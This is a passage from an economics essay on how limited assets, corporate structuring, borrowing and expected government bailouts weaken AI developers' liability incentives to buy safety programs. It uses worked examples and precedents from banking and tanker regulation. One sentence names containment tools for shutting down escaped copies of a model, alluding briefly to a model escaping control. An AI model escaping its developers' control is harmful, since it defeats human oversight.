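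van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, object that even Beard's careful company is behaving oddly. Its owners know that an accident would take any spare cash left inside the company, so they should pay that cash to themselves as dividends. A dollar spent on safety then costs them a full dollar in dividends, and the discount disappears. This argument fits a mature oil company better than a young AI developer that reinvests whatever it earns. With risks as low as those in the example, the disagreement hardly affects the outcome.

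Comparing liability rules is also more complicated when companies pay for care with money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, whose title nearly matches that of Shavell's article, concludes that strict liability then leads to more care than negligence, but some of that care may be excessive. Miceli and Segerson instead compare how rich a company must be before it takes the right amount of care, and find that the required wealth is still lower under negligence.

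The type of precaution matters more for AI. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) shows that a company may overspend on measures that make an accident less likely, but not on measures that only make it less severe. It may drop the second kind altogether, because once the harm exceeds its assets, additional harm costs it nothing.

Suppose the developer already has the basic program and could also buy a containment system that would halve the harm from any disaster, to $500 billion. With a 0.5% yearly risk of disaster, the system would save society an expected $2.5 billion a year. The developer would lose its $100 billion in a disaster either way, so liability gives it no reason to spend money on containment. Tools for quickly finding and shutting down escaped copies of a model could be one example of such a system.

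### Keeping assets out of reach

Owners can arrange their business so that victims have less to collect, which economists call strategic judgment-proofing. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the company's assets as fixed.

Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon describe how shipping and oil companies reacted in 1990, when Congress was about to remove most dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would cut back shipments to the United States in their own tankers. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and to take on the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shipowners prepared to put each tanker in a separate company, so that they could lose only one ship over a spill. The share of tankers in the American trade that belonged to single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991,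 but the comparison starts ten years before the law, so it can't show how much of the rise the law caused.

Competition can favor small companies that can't pay for the accidents they cause. A large company has to earn enough to cover its accidents, while a small company that would go bankrupt instead has lower expected costs and can charge less. In the model that van ’t Veld and colleagues use, only the smallest companies survive when size brings no savings in production or safety.

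Training frontier models has very large economies of scale, so the economic model doesn't imply that tiny companies will replace the leading developers. It applies better to businesses that adapt AI models or run agents, because those businesses need much less capital. A developer might charge a thinly funded business a fee to offer the developer's riskiest service. In states that let victims collect a whole award from any one responsible company, victims could still collect from the developer, but only after showing that it was itself liable.

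A developer could also move a dangerous product into a subsidiary that rents its computers from the parent company. Courts sometimes make owners pay a subsidiary's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but a subsidiary's lack of money does not always justify this. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) cites a well-known case about a taxi business whose owner had divided the cabs among several small corporations. The court refused to make the owner pay merely because the corporations had few assets.

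Borrowing can also protect assets from accident victims. If a borrower goes bankrupt, a lender with secured senior debt has a claim on particular property that comes before the victims' claims. In New York in the 1990s, taxi owners borrowed heavily against their medallions, which were operating permits worth about $275,000 each. People injured by the taxis won in court and then found that most of the medallions' value belonged to lenders.

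Che and Spier show that, for a fixed amount of borrowing, putting lenders first can make companies more careful. In their example, a taxi owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and the business earns another $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. The owner can reduce the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% by taking care, which costs $18 in effort.

If the lender is repaid first, it can always recover its $300 from the medallion, so it charges no interest for risk. The owner keeps the remaining $200 unless there is an accident. Taking care saves the owner 10% of $200, or $20, which is more than the $18 of effort it takes.

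If victims are paid before the lender, the lender gets nothing after an accident and asks for about $333 in return for its $300. That leaves the owner with $167 to lose. Taking care would save the owner an average of $16.70, which is too little to make it worthwhile. Victims then collect $500 per accident instead of $200, but there are twice as many accidents. Their expected uncompensated loss is $100, compared with $80 when the lender is paid first.

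The benefit depends on the owner borrowing no more than the business needs. An owner free to choose would borrow another $200 against the taxi's earnings and spend it where victims can't recover it. The owner would then have nothing left to lose and would take no care. Che and Spier also find in their wider model that an unregulated company borrows up to its full value and takes no precautions.

Suppose the developer in the worked example borrowed $30 billion, gave lenders first claim on $30 billion of its assets, and paid the borrowed money to its shareholders. Victims could then collect only $70 billion, and the developer would drop even the basic program. If it bought computers with the loan instead, victims would lose less, because they could claim the computers' resale value. If it spent the loan on electricity and salaries for training a model, victims could recover some of that money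 only if someone still wanted to buy the model after the disaster.

### What a trillion-dollar developer could actually pay

A developer with a market value of $1 trillion may be unable to pay for a $1 trillion disaster. Market value is the price investors put on the whole business, and for a fast-growing company most of that value comes from profits they expect in the future. If the disaster means that nobody will earn those profits, victims can't collect them.

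After a catastrophe, a government might order the developer's models offline, and customers might leave anyway. The company couldn't easily raise money by selling new shares, because investors would know the money would go to the victims. The model that caused the disaster might be impossible to sell. Chips and data centers would still be worth something, but less if governments restricted AI generally and several developers were selling equipment at once. The company couldn't sell data centers it rents, and secured lenders would be paid before victims from the sale of much of the rest. Insurance would add little, because even the largest policies are small compared with a $1 trillion loss.

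So a $1 trillion company might well have only $100 billion in collectable assets. That figure is an assumption of the example, and the true share would vary between developers. Google's advertising business, for instance, would probably keep much of its value after an AI disaster. Victims could collect from it if they had a claim against the company that owned it, not just against a separate AI subsidiary.

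When a company fails, its owners also lose its franchise value, the future profit it would have made, which victims can't collect. Suppose a disaster would cost the owners $900 billion in franchise value as well as the $100 billion that victims collect. With $1 trillion to lose, the owners would choose the full program without any threat from a court. Even $300 billion of franchise value would raise their potential loss to $400 billion. A developer that can't compensate its victims can therefore still have a strong financial reason to avoid harming them.

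The worked example leaves out franchise value to show the effect of liability alone. Franchise value does not always make up for the weakened threat of liability. A developer that is losing to its rivals may have few future profits to protect. A developer in a close race may think that slowing down for safety would cost it those profits anyway. If a rival's disaster could lead governments to shut down the whole industry, a developer's own precautions do less to protect its future profits. Owners who expect a rescue may hope to keep some of the franchise value after a disaster.

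### When nobody is left to collect

As the harm from a disaster grows, the damages a company expects to pay rise until they equal its total assets. They stay at that level as the harm grows further, then fall to zero if the disaster leaves no working court or no one to bring a claim. Having more assets would not help in this last case, which Trout treats as an "extreme judgment-proof problem".

The possibility that a disaster would destroy the courts weakens liability even if most disasters would not. If a quarter of the disasters in the example were so much worse that no court survived them, the developer's chance of having to pay would be at most 75%. It would expect to pay $0.75 billion a year with no safety program, compared with a total of $0.775 billion with the basic program. Considering liability alone, it would now do best with no safety program, although the full program would be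 worth even more to everyone else than before.

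## What an expected rescue adds

In the worked example, a developer with $100 billion to lose chooses the basic safety program but not the full one. If its owners think the government will step in after a disaster, they may expect to lose less. How much less depends on whether the government would protect the owners, the lenders or the victims.

### Protecting the owners

Suppose the owners think there is a probability r that the government would cover all their losses after a disaster. Their expected loss in a disaster falls from A, the company's collectable assets, to (1 − r)A. The company now looks for the lowest value of:

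x + p(x)(1 − r)min(H, A)

The owners will pay for the basic program only if they stand to lose at least $80 billion in a disaster, and their expected loss falls below that once r is above 20%. At r = 60%, they expect to lose $40 billion. The yearly cost to the company is then $0.4 billion with no program, $0.6 billion with the basic one and $2.04 billion with the full one, so it chooses no program.

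In the formula, an expected rescue has the same effect as a chance of escaping liability. A court can sometimes make up for that chance by raising the award, but this may not work when a rescue is expected, because a larger award is more likely to bankrupt the company and so trigger the rescue.

Governments are also more likely to step in after a very large disaster than after a moderate one. Suppose the developer could cause either a $50 billion accident, after which nobody would rescue it, or the $1 trillion disaster, after which it has a 60% chance of rescue. The owners expect to lose $50 billion in the accident but only $40 billion in the disaster, so they would pay more to prevent the accident even though the disaster does 20 times as much harm.

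A rescue can also protect the owners' future profits, or franchise value. If a rescue would save $900 billion of franchise value as well as the $100 billion, the owners would drop the full program once r was above 60% and the basic program once r was above 92%.

### Protecting only the lenders

A rescue that repays only the lenders still affects the owners, through the interest they pay.

Suppose lenders provided $50 billion of the developer's $100 billion, and victims would take the full $100 billion after a disaster. (Lenders with a first claim on particular property would be safer.) With no safety program, the owners expect to lose $0.5 billion a year, and the lenders charge them about $0.5 billion a year in extra interest to cover their own expected loss, for a total of $1.0 billion. With the basic program, the owners pay $0.4 billion for the program, expect to lose $0.25 billion and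 pay $0.25 billion in extra interest, for a total of $0.9 billion. They choose the program, partly because it gets them cheaper loans.

Now suppose the lenders expect the government to repay them. A rescue that lenders and investors expect but no law promises is called an implicit guarantee. The lenders stop charging for the risk, so the owners face costs of $0.5 billion without the program and $0.65 billion with it, and they drop the program.

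This calculation assumes that lenders can see which program the developer runs and charge interest accordingly. If they can't, they have to guess, and the developer pays the same interest whichever program it runs.

| Lenders' position | No program | Basic program | Full program | Owners' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They see the risk and would bear it | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion | Basic |
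| They expect the government to repay them | $0.5 billion | $0.65 billion | $2.05 billion | None |
| They would bear the risk but can't see the program, and assume there isn't one | $1.0 billion | $1.15 billion | $2.55 billion | None |

Lenders who can't see the program give the developer no reason to buy it, so guaranteeing their loans doesn't change the developer's decision. But not every lender has to be well informed. The owners have $50 billion of their own at stake and would have to face a loss of $80 billion to buy the program, so it is enough if the lenders behind $30 billion of the debt adjust the interest they charge to reflect whether the developer has it.

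The effect of a rescue also depends on how much the developer owes. If it owed only $20 billion, the owners would have $80 billion of their own to lose, and a guarantee for the lenders wouldn't change the owners' choice. A company that raises nearly all its money by selling shares gains little from a rescue of its lenders.

### A guarantee as an option

Economists have a standard way to price this kind of protection. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, treated a guarantee as a put option, which is a right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. If a company's assets fall below what it owes, the guarantee in effect lets the company and its lenders sell those assets to the government for the full amount of the debt, and the government loses the difference.

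An option is worth more when the underlying asset is riskier. Suppose a company has $100 billion in assets and $50 billion of guaranteed debt. It can keep the assets safe or make a bet that is equally likely to leave it with $160 billion or $40 billion. On average the bet makes no money. But after the debt is repaid, the owners end up with either $110 billion or nothing, an average of $55 billion, compared with $50 billion if the company keeps the assets safe. The extra $5 billion comes from the government, which has an even chance of having to pay the lenders $10 billion.

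In the developer's case, guaranteeing $50 billion of debt costs the government an average of $0.5 billion a year with no safety program, $0.25 billion with the basic one and $0.05 billion with the full one. The basic program would cost the owners $0.4 billion, and $0.25 billion of the benefit would go to the government.

If the government charged a fee for the loan guarantee equal to its expected cost, the owners would face the same totals as they do with well-informed lenders and would again choose the basic program. A flat fee would not lead them to do so. Even a fee equal to the expected cost would not get them to choose the full program, because it would cover only the lenders' losses, not the $900 billion of harm that the company can't pay for.

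An accurate fee is also harder to set for AI than for banks. The Kansas City Fed's *A method for estimating the price of stablecoin insurance* applies Merton's approach to digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. The calculation uses the value of the issuer's assets and how much that value varies. For a developer whose main danger is one rare disaster, the variation in an ordinary year would be a very poor measure of the risk.

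### Do lenders really pay attention?

Most of the evidence comes from banking. Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016) review it in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking*. They consider it well established that depositors and other creditors can recognize a bank in trouble, because they withdraw their money or demand higher interest. It is much less clear that this response changes what managers do beforehand. In a study they discuss, Bliss and Flannery found little sign that investors influenced managers at large American bank holding companies, where their influence should have been strongest.

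In the run-up to the 2008 crisis, the prices of securities issued by Citigroup, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers began to fall relative to the market only in the second half of 2007, well after the banks had bought their risky mortgage assets. Lehman's senior debt traded near its full value until just before the bank failed. Cordella and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that lenders can discipline a bank. But lenders who understood the risk and expected a rescue would have produced much the same price, so we can't tell from the Lehman case whether lenders missed the risk or relied on an implicit guarantee.

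Their evidence from European stress tests is harder to explain that way. Regulators published how much troubled government debt each bank held, which investors apparently hadn't known. Share prices then fell more sharply, and the cost of insuring bank debt rose more sharply, at the banks that held the most.

Lenders to an AI developer probably know even less about its risks than a bank's creditors know about the bank's. A bank's creditors can at least ask about bad loans, which they understand. Few lenders could judge whether a model might help someone make a pathogen, and a lender with a first claim on chips or a data center has little need to find out. The safety frameworks that state laws now require might help, and so might a loan contract that made the basic program a condition. Without such measures, lenders may do little to restrain a developer's risk-taking, so guaranteeing their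 loans might remove little discipline.

### Relief for victims

Suppose the government pays the victims the full $1 trillion, takes over their claims and collects the developer's $100 billion. The owners lose exactly what they would have lost in court, and the developer still chooses the basic program.

This kind of relief could even strengthen the incentive. If thousands of separate victims had only a 70% chance of proving that the developer was responsible, the developer would choose no program. A government with better investigators might raise that chance to 90%, and the developer would then go back to the basic program.

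If the relief replaces the victims' claims and the government never bills the company, the owners lose nothing in a disaster. They then spend nothing on safety, as they would if they were certain of a rescue.

The government might also pay part of the loss and let the developer subtract that amount from what it owes. In a $1 trillion disaster, $500 billion of relief would still leave $500 billion in claims, five times what the developer has, so its owners would be no better off. Relief would have to exceed $920 billion before the developer dropped the basic program. But in a $90 billion accident, $50 billion of relief would reduce what the developer owes from $90 billion to $40 billion. So when the government does not recover the money, relief weakens incentives most in accidents that the developer could have paid for itself.

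Recovery also depends on whether the government wants to collect. If it needs the developer's services or fears the effects of the developer's collapse, it may settle for much less than $100 billion. The owners then keep the difference, so relief for victims becomes a partial rescue of the company.

### Can a rescue make owners more careful?

Some economists argue that an expected rescue can reduce risk-taking, because people take better care of a business that is worth more to them.

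American banks paid a fixed rate for deposit insurance whatever risks they took. This should have encouraged recklessness, yet the system seemed to work well for most of 50 years and ran into serious trouble only in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) argued that limits on competition had made a bank's charter, its license to operate, very profitable. As competition grew, charters lost value, and banks with less to lose bought riskier assets and held less capital. Keeley found this relationship in a 1988 working paper, using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.

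Keeley's evidence supports the idea that franchise value makes owners careful. It does not show that a rescue makes them careful, because his banks would have lost their charters if they had failed. If a rescue lets owners keep their future profits after causing a disaster, those profits give them no reason to prevent one.

The argument works better for a rescue from events the company did not cause. Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, consider a central bank that commits in advance to rescue banks only in certain circumstances, such as a severe economic shock. Even a careful bank could fail in such a shock. The promise makes it more likely to survive and collect its future profits, so it has more to gain from being careful the rest of the time. They call this the "value effect" and show that it can outweigh moral hazard.

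Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, apply the idea to banks that can bring each other down. They compare a well-run bank among dangerous neighbors to someone watching their cholesterol on a plane that is likely to crash. In their model, a rescue stops one bank's failure from spreading, but it also leaves the owners of the failed bank with a share δ of the profit they would have made. If the other bank fails with probability 1 − q, and its failure spreads with probability α, the expectation of a rescue makes a bank more careful when:

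α(1 − q) > δ

A rescue removes the danger that a rival's failure will spread to a bank, but it also rewards failure by letting a failed bank's owners keep some of the profit. If a rival has a 10% chance of failing and its failure has a 50% chance of spreading, the rescue removes a 5% danger from outside. The owners of a failed bank must then keep less than 5% of the profit, or the rescue does more harm than good.

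An AI developer faces a similar danger if a rival's disaster could lead governments to shut down the whole industry. Suppose the developer in the example makes $17 billion a year in profit, there is a 1% chance each year that a rival's disaster will end those profits, and investors discount future profits at 5% a year. The developer's franchise value would then be about $280 billion. With its $100 billion in collectable assets, the owners would have about $380 billion to lose, slightly less than the $400 billion needed to make the full program worthwhile.

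If the government promises to keep blameless developers in business, the franchise value rises to about $340 billion. The owners then have $440 billion to lose, so they choose the full program. But they would go back to the basic program if the promise also let owners who caused a disaster keep more than about 12% of their future profits.

The government would have to tell blameless developers from guilty ones, perhaps within days. A recession is easy to recognize, and no single bank causes it. After an AI disaster, however, investigators might need months to learn whose model was involved, and two developers might both have contributed. A developer that expected protection would also have less reason to keep its own systems separate from a rival's. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski find that this neglect can cancel the benefit of an expected rescue unless protecting oneself is expensive anyway.

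A guarantee for lenders can also have a value effect, because cheaper loans mean more profit for the owners to protect. Cordella and colleagues show when this outweighs the loss of lender discipline. Their algebra implies a simple test. The guarantee makes a bank safer only if the share of its debt whose interest tracks its risk is smaller than its chance of failure. In their numerical example the dividing line is 38.5%, but the bank in it is extraordinarily risky. It fails 46% of the time if no lenders track its risk and 30% of the time if all of them do. Guaranteeing all its debt brings the figure to 38.5% in both cases. (They offer these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.)

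For a developer with a 1% chance of disaster, by the same test, a guarantee would be harmful if more than about 1% of its debt tracked its safety. The threshold is this low because lenders charge little for a rare risk, so a guarantee saves the owners little. A young developer could easily fail for ordinary business reasons, and a guarantee that also covered those failures would be worth more to it, but that would be a much broader promise than a rescue after a catastrophe.

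Cordella and colleagues also find that a guarantee makes a bank less willing to pay for openness about its risks, and more willing to borrow. When banks can choose how much to borrow, the extra borrowing means that guarantees increase risk overall. They could not establish this with algebra alone and relied partly on simulations. Regulators limit borrowing by banks, but AI developers face no similar rule. If the developer replaced $30 billion of its owners' money with guaranteed loans, the owners would have only $20 billion at stake. The most they would pay to halve a 1% risk would fall from $250 million a year to $100 million.

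None of this work supports protecting the people who chose the risk. Cordella and colleagues conclude that bailing out shareholders always worsens incentives, however the bank finances itself. The evidence on government support for banks in general is mixed, though Brandao-Marques and co-authors find that it is associated with more risk-taking in an international sample of rated banks.

The government could reward care by rescuing only companies that had taken precautions. Suppose the developer had a 60% chance of rescue if it ran at least the basic program and no chance otherwise. It would face $1.0 billion without the program and $0.6 billion with it, so it would have a stronger reason to buy the program than if there were no rescue. But the government would have to refuse help to a careless developer even when its collapse would do as much damage to everyone else as a careful developer's.

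### Which penalties still work

A rescue weakens damages more directly than any other penalty, because damages come due when the government steps in. A fine imposed after the disaster has the same problem. If the company is bankrupt, the fine takes money from victims, and if the government is keeping the company in business, the government ends up paying itself.

A fine that the company pays before any disaster comes out of the owners' profits, whatever they expect to happen later. With a 60% chance of rescue, the developer saves $200 million a year by running no program instead of the basic one. A yearly fine above that amount for having no program would make the basic program more profitable, if regulators always noticed. The American AI statutes allow nothing close to that for a single violation. The European Commission's maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be enough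 to get the basic program, but getting the full program would require a fine above $1.64 billion a year for anything less.

A government rescue of the company does not cancel personal sanctions on its managers, but those sanctions could weaken if the government needed the same managers to run the company afterward.

The table shows which penalties would still give the developer a reason to be careful, assuming they are large enough and are enforced.

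| What the government does after a disaster | Fines paid before it | Damages | Personal sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes, up to the company's collectable assets | Yes |
| Rescues the owners | Yes | Less, the more likely the rescue | Yes, unless it needs the managers |
| Repays the lenders and lets the owners lose everything | Yes | Partly: owners lose their stake, but lenders stop charging for risk | Yes |
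| Pays victims and recovers what it can from the company | Yes | Yes, as much as with no relief | Yes |
| Pays victims in full in place of their claims | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rescues only companies that did not cause the disaster | Yes | Yes, and owners have more future profit to protect | Yes |

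## Whether a refusal to rescue is believable

The developer in the worked example drops even its basic safety program once its owners think a rescue is more than 20% likely. A government could try to prevent this by announcing that it will never rescue an AI company. The owners would then have to judge whether the government would keep its word after a disaster, when the company was about to close.

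### Why the promise is hard to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if a government wants to announce it in advance but would rather abandon it when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government wants nobody to live. The government can announce that it will never build dams to protect houses there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they expect the government to protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build on the plain.

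Applied to rescues, the argument has four premises:

1. After a disaster, the company's collapse would do more damage than a rescue would cost.
2. The government decides at that point, and nothing it said earlier binds it.
3. It gives too little weight to how a rescue would affect other companies' behavior.
4. Owners and lenders know all this in advance.

Suppose hospitals, banks and government offices run on the developer's models, so its collapse would do $300 billion of damage on top of the $1 trillion disaster. A rescue would use $100 billion of public money to pay victims in the company's place. That money goes from taxpayers to victims, so it isn't lost, but suppose raising it costs the economy $30 billion. After a disaster, the government rescues the company because doing so prevents $300 billion of damage at a cost of $30 billion.

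Before any disaster, the comparison favors refusing:

| | Owners are sure there will be no rescue | Owners are sure there will be one |
|---|---|---|
| Safety program they choose | Basic | None |
| Yearly chance of disaster | 0.5% | 1% |
| Price of the program plus expected direct harm | $5.4 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected cost of the collapse or rescue | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total yearly cost to society | $6.9 billion | $10.3 billion |

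If the owners believed that a rescue would be refused, society would save $3.4 billion a year. They don't believe it, because they too can compare $300 billion with $30 billion.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A government might let the company collapse so that other companies believe it will refuse to rescue them. Restraining one similar developer would save $3.4 billion a year, which is worth $68 billion at a discount rate of 5%, but the rescue saves $270 billion now. The refusal would have to restrain four other developers to be just barely worthwhile. Politicians who expect to leave office in a few years would give the future benefit even less weight.

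In September 2008 the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. A day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* describes that year's rescues as escalating from the bank Bear Stearns to all of Wall Street, because officials feared that doing nothing would wreck the economy.

James Buchanan's *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975) explains why a kind government's refusal to rescue may not be believable. A Samaritan would most like to help someone who is also working, but would rather help an idle person than leave them with nothing. The other person gets help either way and so has less reason to work. Buchanan considers letting the Samaritan escape this problem by handing the decision to an agent instructed not to give in. A legislature does something like this when it forbids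 a central bank to lend to a failing company.

Chari and Kehoe (2016), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, show that rescues can do harm even where markets work well without them. In their model, lenders use the threat of bankruptcy to make managers work hard. Bankruptcy is costly, but everyone accepts the cost in advance because the threat is useful. Once a company is failing, bankruptcy can no longer change what its managers did, so a well-meaning government rescues the company to avoid the cost. Managers foresee this, and the threat stops working. Chari and Kehoe therefore recommend limiting how much companies borrow and taxing their size, which makes governments less tempted to rescue them and doesn't rely on a promise to refuse.

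### Why companies gain by failing together

In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, Farhi and Tirole (2012) study help that a government can't aim at one company. An interest rate cut helps every borrower and has costs for the economy even if only one bank needs it, so a central bank makes the cut only when many banks are in trouble. A bank that took the same risks as its rivals gets help when they all fail, while a cautious bank has given up profit to stay safe and has little use for the help. Each bank therefore has more reason to take a risk as more of the others take it.

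Suppose there are five AI developers, and one failing alone would do $20 billion of further damage because its customers could move to the other four. The government would not spend $30 billion to prevent that. If all five failed at once, customers would have nowhere to go and the damage might be $300 billion, so the government would step in. A developer choosing between two suppliers of computing power then has a reason to pick the one its rivals use, even if that supplier is slightly more likely to fail. It also has less reason to avoid a training method with a hidden flaw if every rival has adopted the method too. (Developers share suppliers and methods for many ordinary reasons, so the fact that they do is not evidence that they are counting on a rescue.)

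### Penalties that would destroy the company

A prosecutor who threatens to ruin a company can face the same problem as a government that threatens not to rescue it. If the public depends on the company, carrying out the threat also hurts the public.

In March 2002 the Justice Department charged Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, with obstruction of justice for destroying documents about its client Enron. Clients left, a jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury incorrect instructions, but by then little of the firm was left.

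Ten years after Andersen's collapse, prosecutors treated HSBC differently. The bank admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million, and it had also broken American sanctions. In December 2012 it agreed to pay about $1.9 billion, roughly 9% of its pretax profit that year, and to accept an outside monitor. In return, the Justice Department deferred the prosecution, filing charges that it would drop after five years if the bank kept to the agreement. In 2016 Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that the department's leaders, fearing for the financial system, had overruled prosecutors who wanted to prosecute the bank.

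For his book *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett collected more than 250 agreements to defer or drop a prosecution. He argues that prosecutors compromise too readily with the largest companies, and that many of the agreements carried no criminal fine and required little checking of whether the company had reformed.

Other writers dispute the fear behind these agreements. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. But prosecutors choose whom to charge, and may have spared the companies most likely to collapse. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014, paid almost $9 billion and survived, but regulators had spared it the penalty that could have destroyed its American business, the loss of its licenses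 there.

Jed Rakoff, a federal judge who reviewed Garrett's book, would rather prosecute individual executives than companies. That would avoid the choice between a weak penalty and a ruined company, unless the company can't run without the executives.

The threats that would hurt AI developers most are also the hardest to believe. A permanent order to take every model offline would ruin most developers and leave their customers without service, so a regulator would hesitate to issue one. A temporary order is easier to carry out. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its most advanced models to comply with a government export control directive, as Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*. After Anthropic took steps to address officials' safety concerns, it had permission to restore the models by the end of the month.

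Fines can also be large enough to matter without threatening the company's survival. A yearly fine of just over $1.64 billion would get the developer to adopt the full safety program. That is about 8% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, so a regulator could impose it without expecting hospitals to lose their software.

### Can a government bind itself?

After 2008, governments tried to make refusals to rescue banks more believable. In 2010 Congress barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to a single failing company, so its emergency lending programs must now be open to a broad group. The largest banks must also write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how the authorities could wind them down without a panic.

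International rules now require those banks to issue long-term bonds that can absorb losses. If a bank fails, the authorities can cancel its shares and turn the bonds into new shares, which makes the bondholders the new owners. If this works, the government can let the old owners lose everything without closing the bank or interrupting cash machines and payments, and the first premise of the time-inconsistency argument no longer holds.

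Investors seem to have taken the change seriously. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019) compared the cost of insuring the largest American banks' debt against default before and after Lehman's failure. Adjusting for how close each bank was to insolvency, they found that lenders charged much more for the same risk afterwards, and inferred that lenders had become much less confident of a rescue. This inference depends on measuring insolvency risk correctly, because lenders would also charge more if they had learned that banks were riskier than their accounts suggested.

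The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, was more cautious in its 2021 evaluation of the reforms. It found that the largest banks' borrowing advantage had shrunk since the reforms began but not disappeared, and that governments still supported some failing banks.

The failures of 2023 then tested the new arrangements. In March, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed within three days of each other. Deposit insurance covered only the first $250,000 in an account, and about 90% of the money at the two banks was above that limit. The government protected all the deposits but not the shareholders, and it removed the senior managers.

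Credit Suisse was the harder test, because it was one of the global banks that the reforms were designed for. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready that would have made its bondholders take losses, but they instead arranged a sale to UBS, a rival bank, with large public loans and guarantees. Shareholders received about 3 billion francs. Holders of one special class of bonds lost about 16 billion francs, but ordinary bondholders lost nothing. In October 2025 a Swiss court held that writing off the special bonds had been unlawful.

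In 2023 the banks' owners lost all or most of their money, which preserves much of owners' reason to be careful, but many of the banks' lenders and depositors escaped losses. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending program, set up that March, complied with the 2010 rule because it was open to banks generally. On Farhi and Tirole's argument, however, a rule that allows only general help makes failing together more attractive to companies.

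AI developers don't have to write living wills. The American AI statutes require plans for preventing catastrophes, but not for keeping a bankrupt developer's models running. A court could in principle sell the models and data centers to a new owner and give the money to victims. Customers would keep their service, and the old owners would get nothing. A sale would work badly if the disaster had shown that the models were unsafe to run.

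### What AI companies have asked for

A developer could need public help because it fails financially, for example by committing to data centers that its customers don't need, or because its model does more damage than the developer can pay for. Since 2025, most of the public argument about rescuing AI companies has been about financial failure.

The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on October 17, 2025, for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Cowen noted that the government insures nuclear plants and asked whether it would end up insuring AI companies too. Altman replied that when something gets big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", as it had been in financial crises. He thought this would also happen with AI, given the effect he expected it to have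 on the economy.

Altman added that he did not want the government to write OpenAI's insurance policies, and that he meant "insurer of last resort" differently from Cowen. Cowen had asked about accidents and Altman answered with examples from finance, so it isn't clear that Altman expected the government to pay for a catastrophe. His answer is still evidence that the head of a frontier developer thought some public backstop was likely, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took less care as a result.

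Three weeks later, on November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that makes it possible to finance chips for data centers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she said, "Exactly". She later said that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. On November 6, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions.

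The retraction did not satisfy Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. On November 18 she wrote to two White House officials, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to ask whether they had plans for an "explicit or implicit backstop" for any AI company (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In a second letter, sent to Altman in January 2026, she said that Sacks had not replied. She noted that OpenAI had asked the White House in October for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing, including equipment for the power grid. Altman's denial covered OpenAI's own data centers, but OpenAI, which had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, would also benefit from help for the whole industry.

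Warren also suspected that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the rest of the economy so that the government would have to help. The models above predict that a company that wanted a rescue would do this. Her evidence was OpenAI's deals and its requests for support, but a company that expected enormous demand would have made many of the same deals.

Friar was describing a loan guarantee, which would not have paid the victims of an AI disaster. In its simplest form, a loan guarantee repays lenders if the borrower fails, whatever the cause. If a guarantee on loans for OpenAI's chips worked that way, it would protect the lenders even after a catastrophe, so they would have less reason to ask how safe the company's models were.

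A limit on what developers owe is the kind of help that would directly cover a catastrophe. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would have provided one. Treasury Secretary Bessent has opposed such exemptions. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer write in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that the White House nonetheless urged federal agencies on November 12, 2026 to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. They call this a covert bailout, law professor Cheryl Block's term for help that doesn't look like a payment, and say it protects developers from damages over incidents like the Hugging Face breach. The White House presented the move as an update of aging rules.

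### Promises not to rescue

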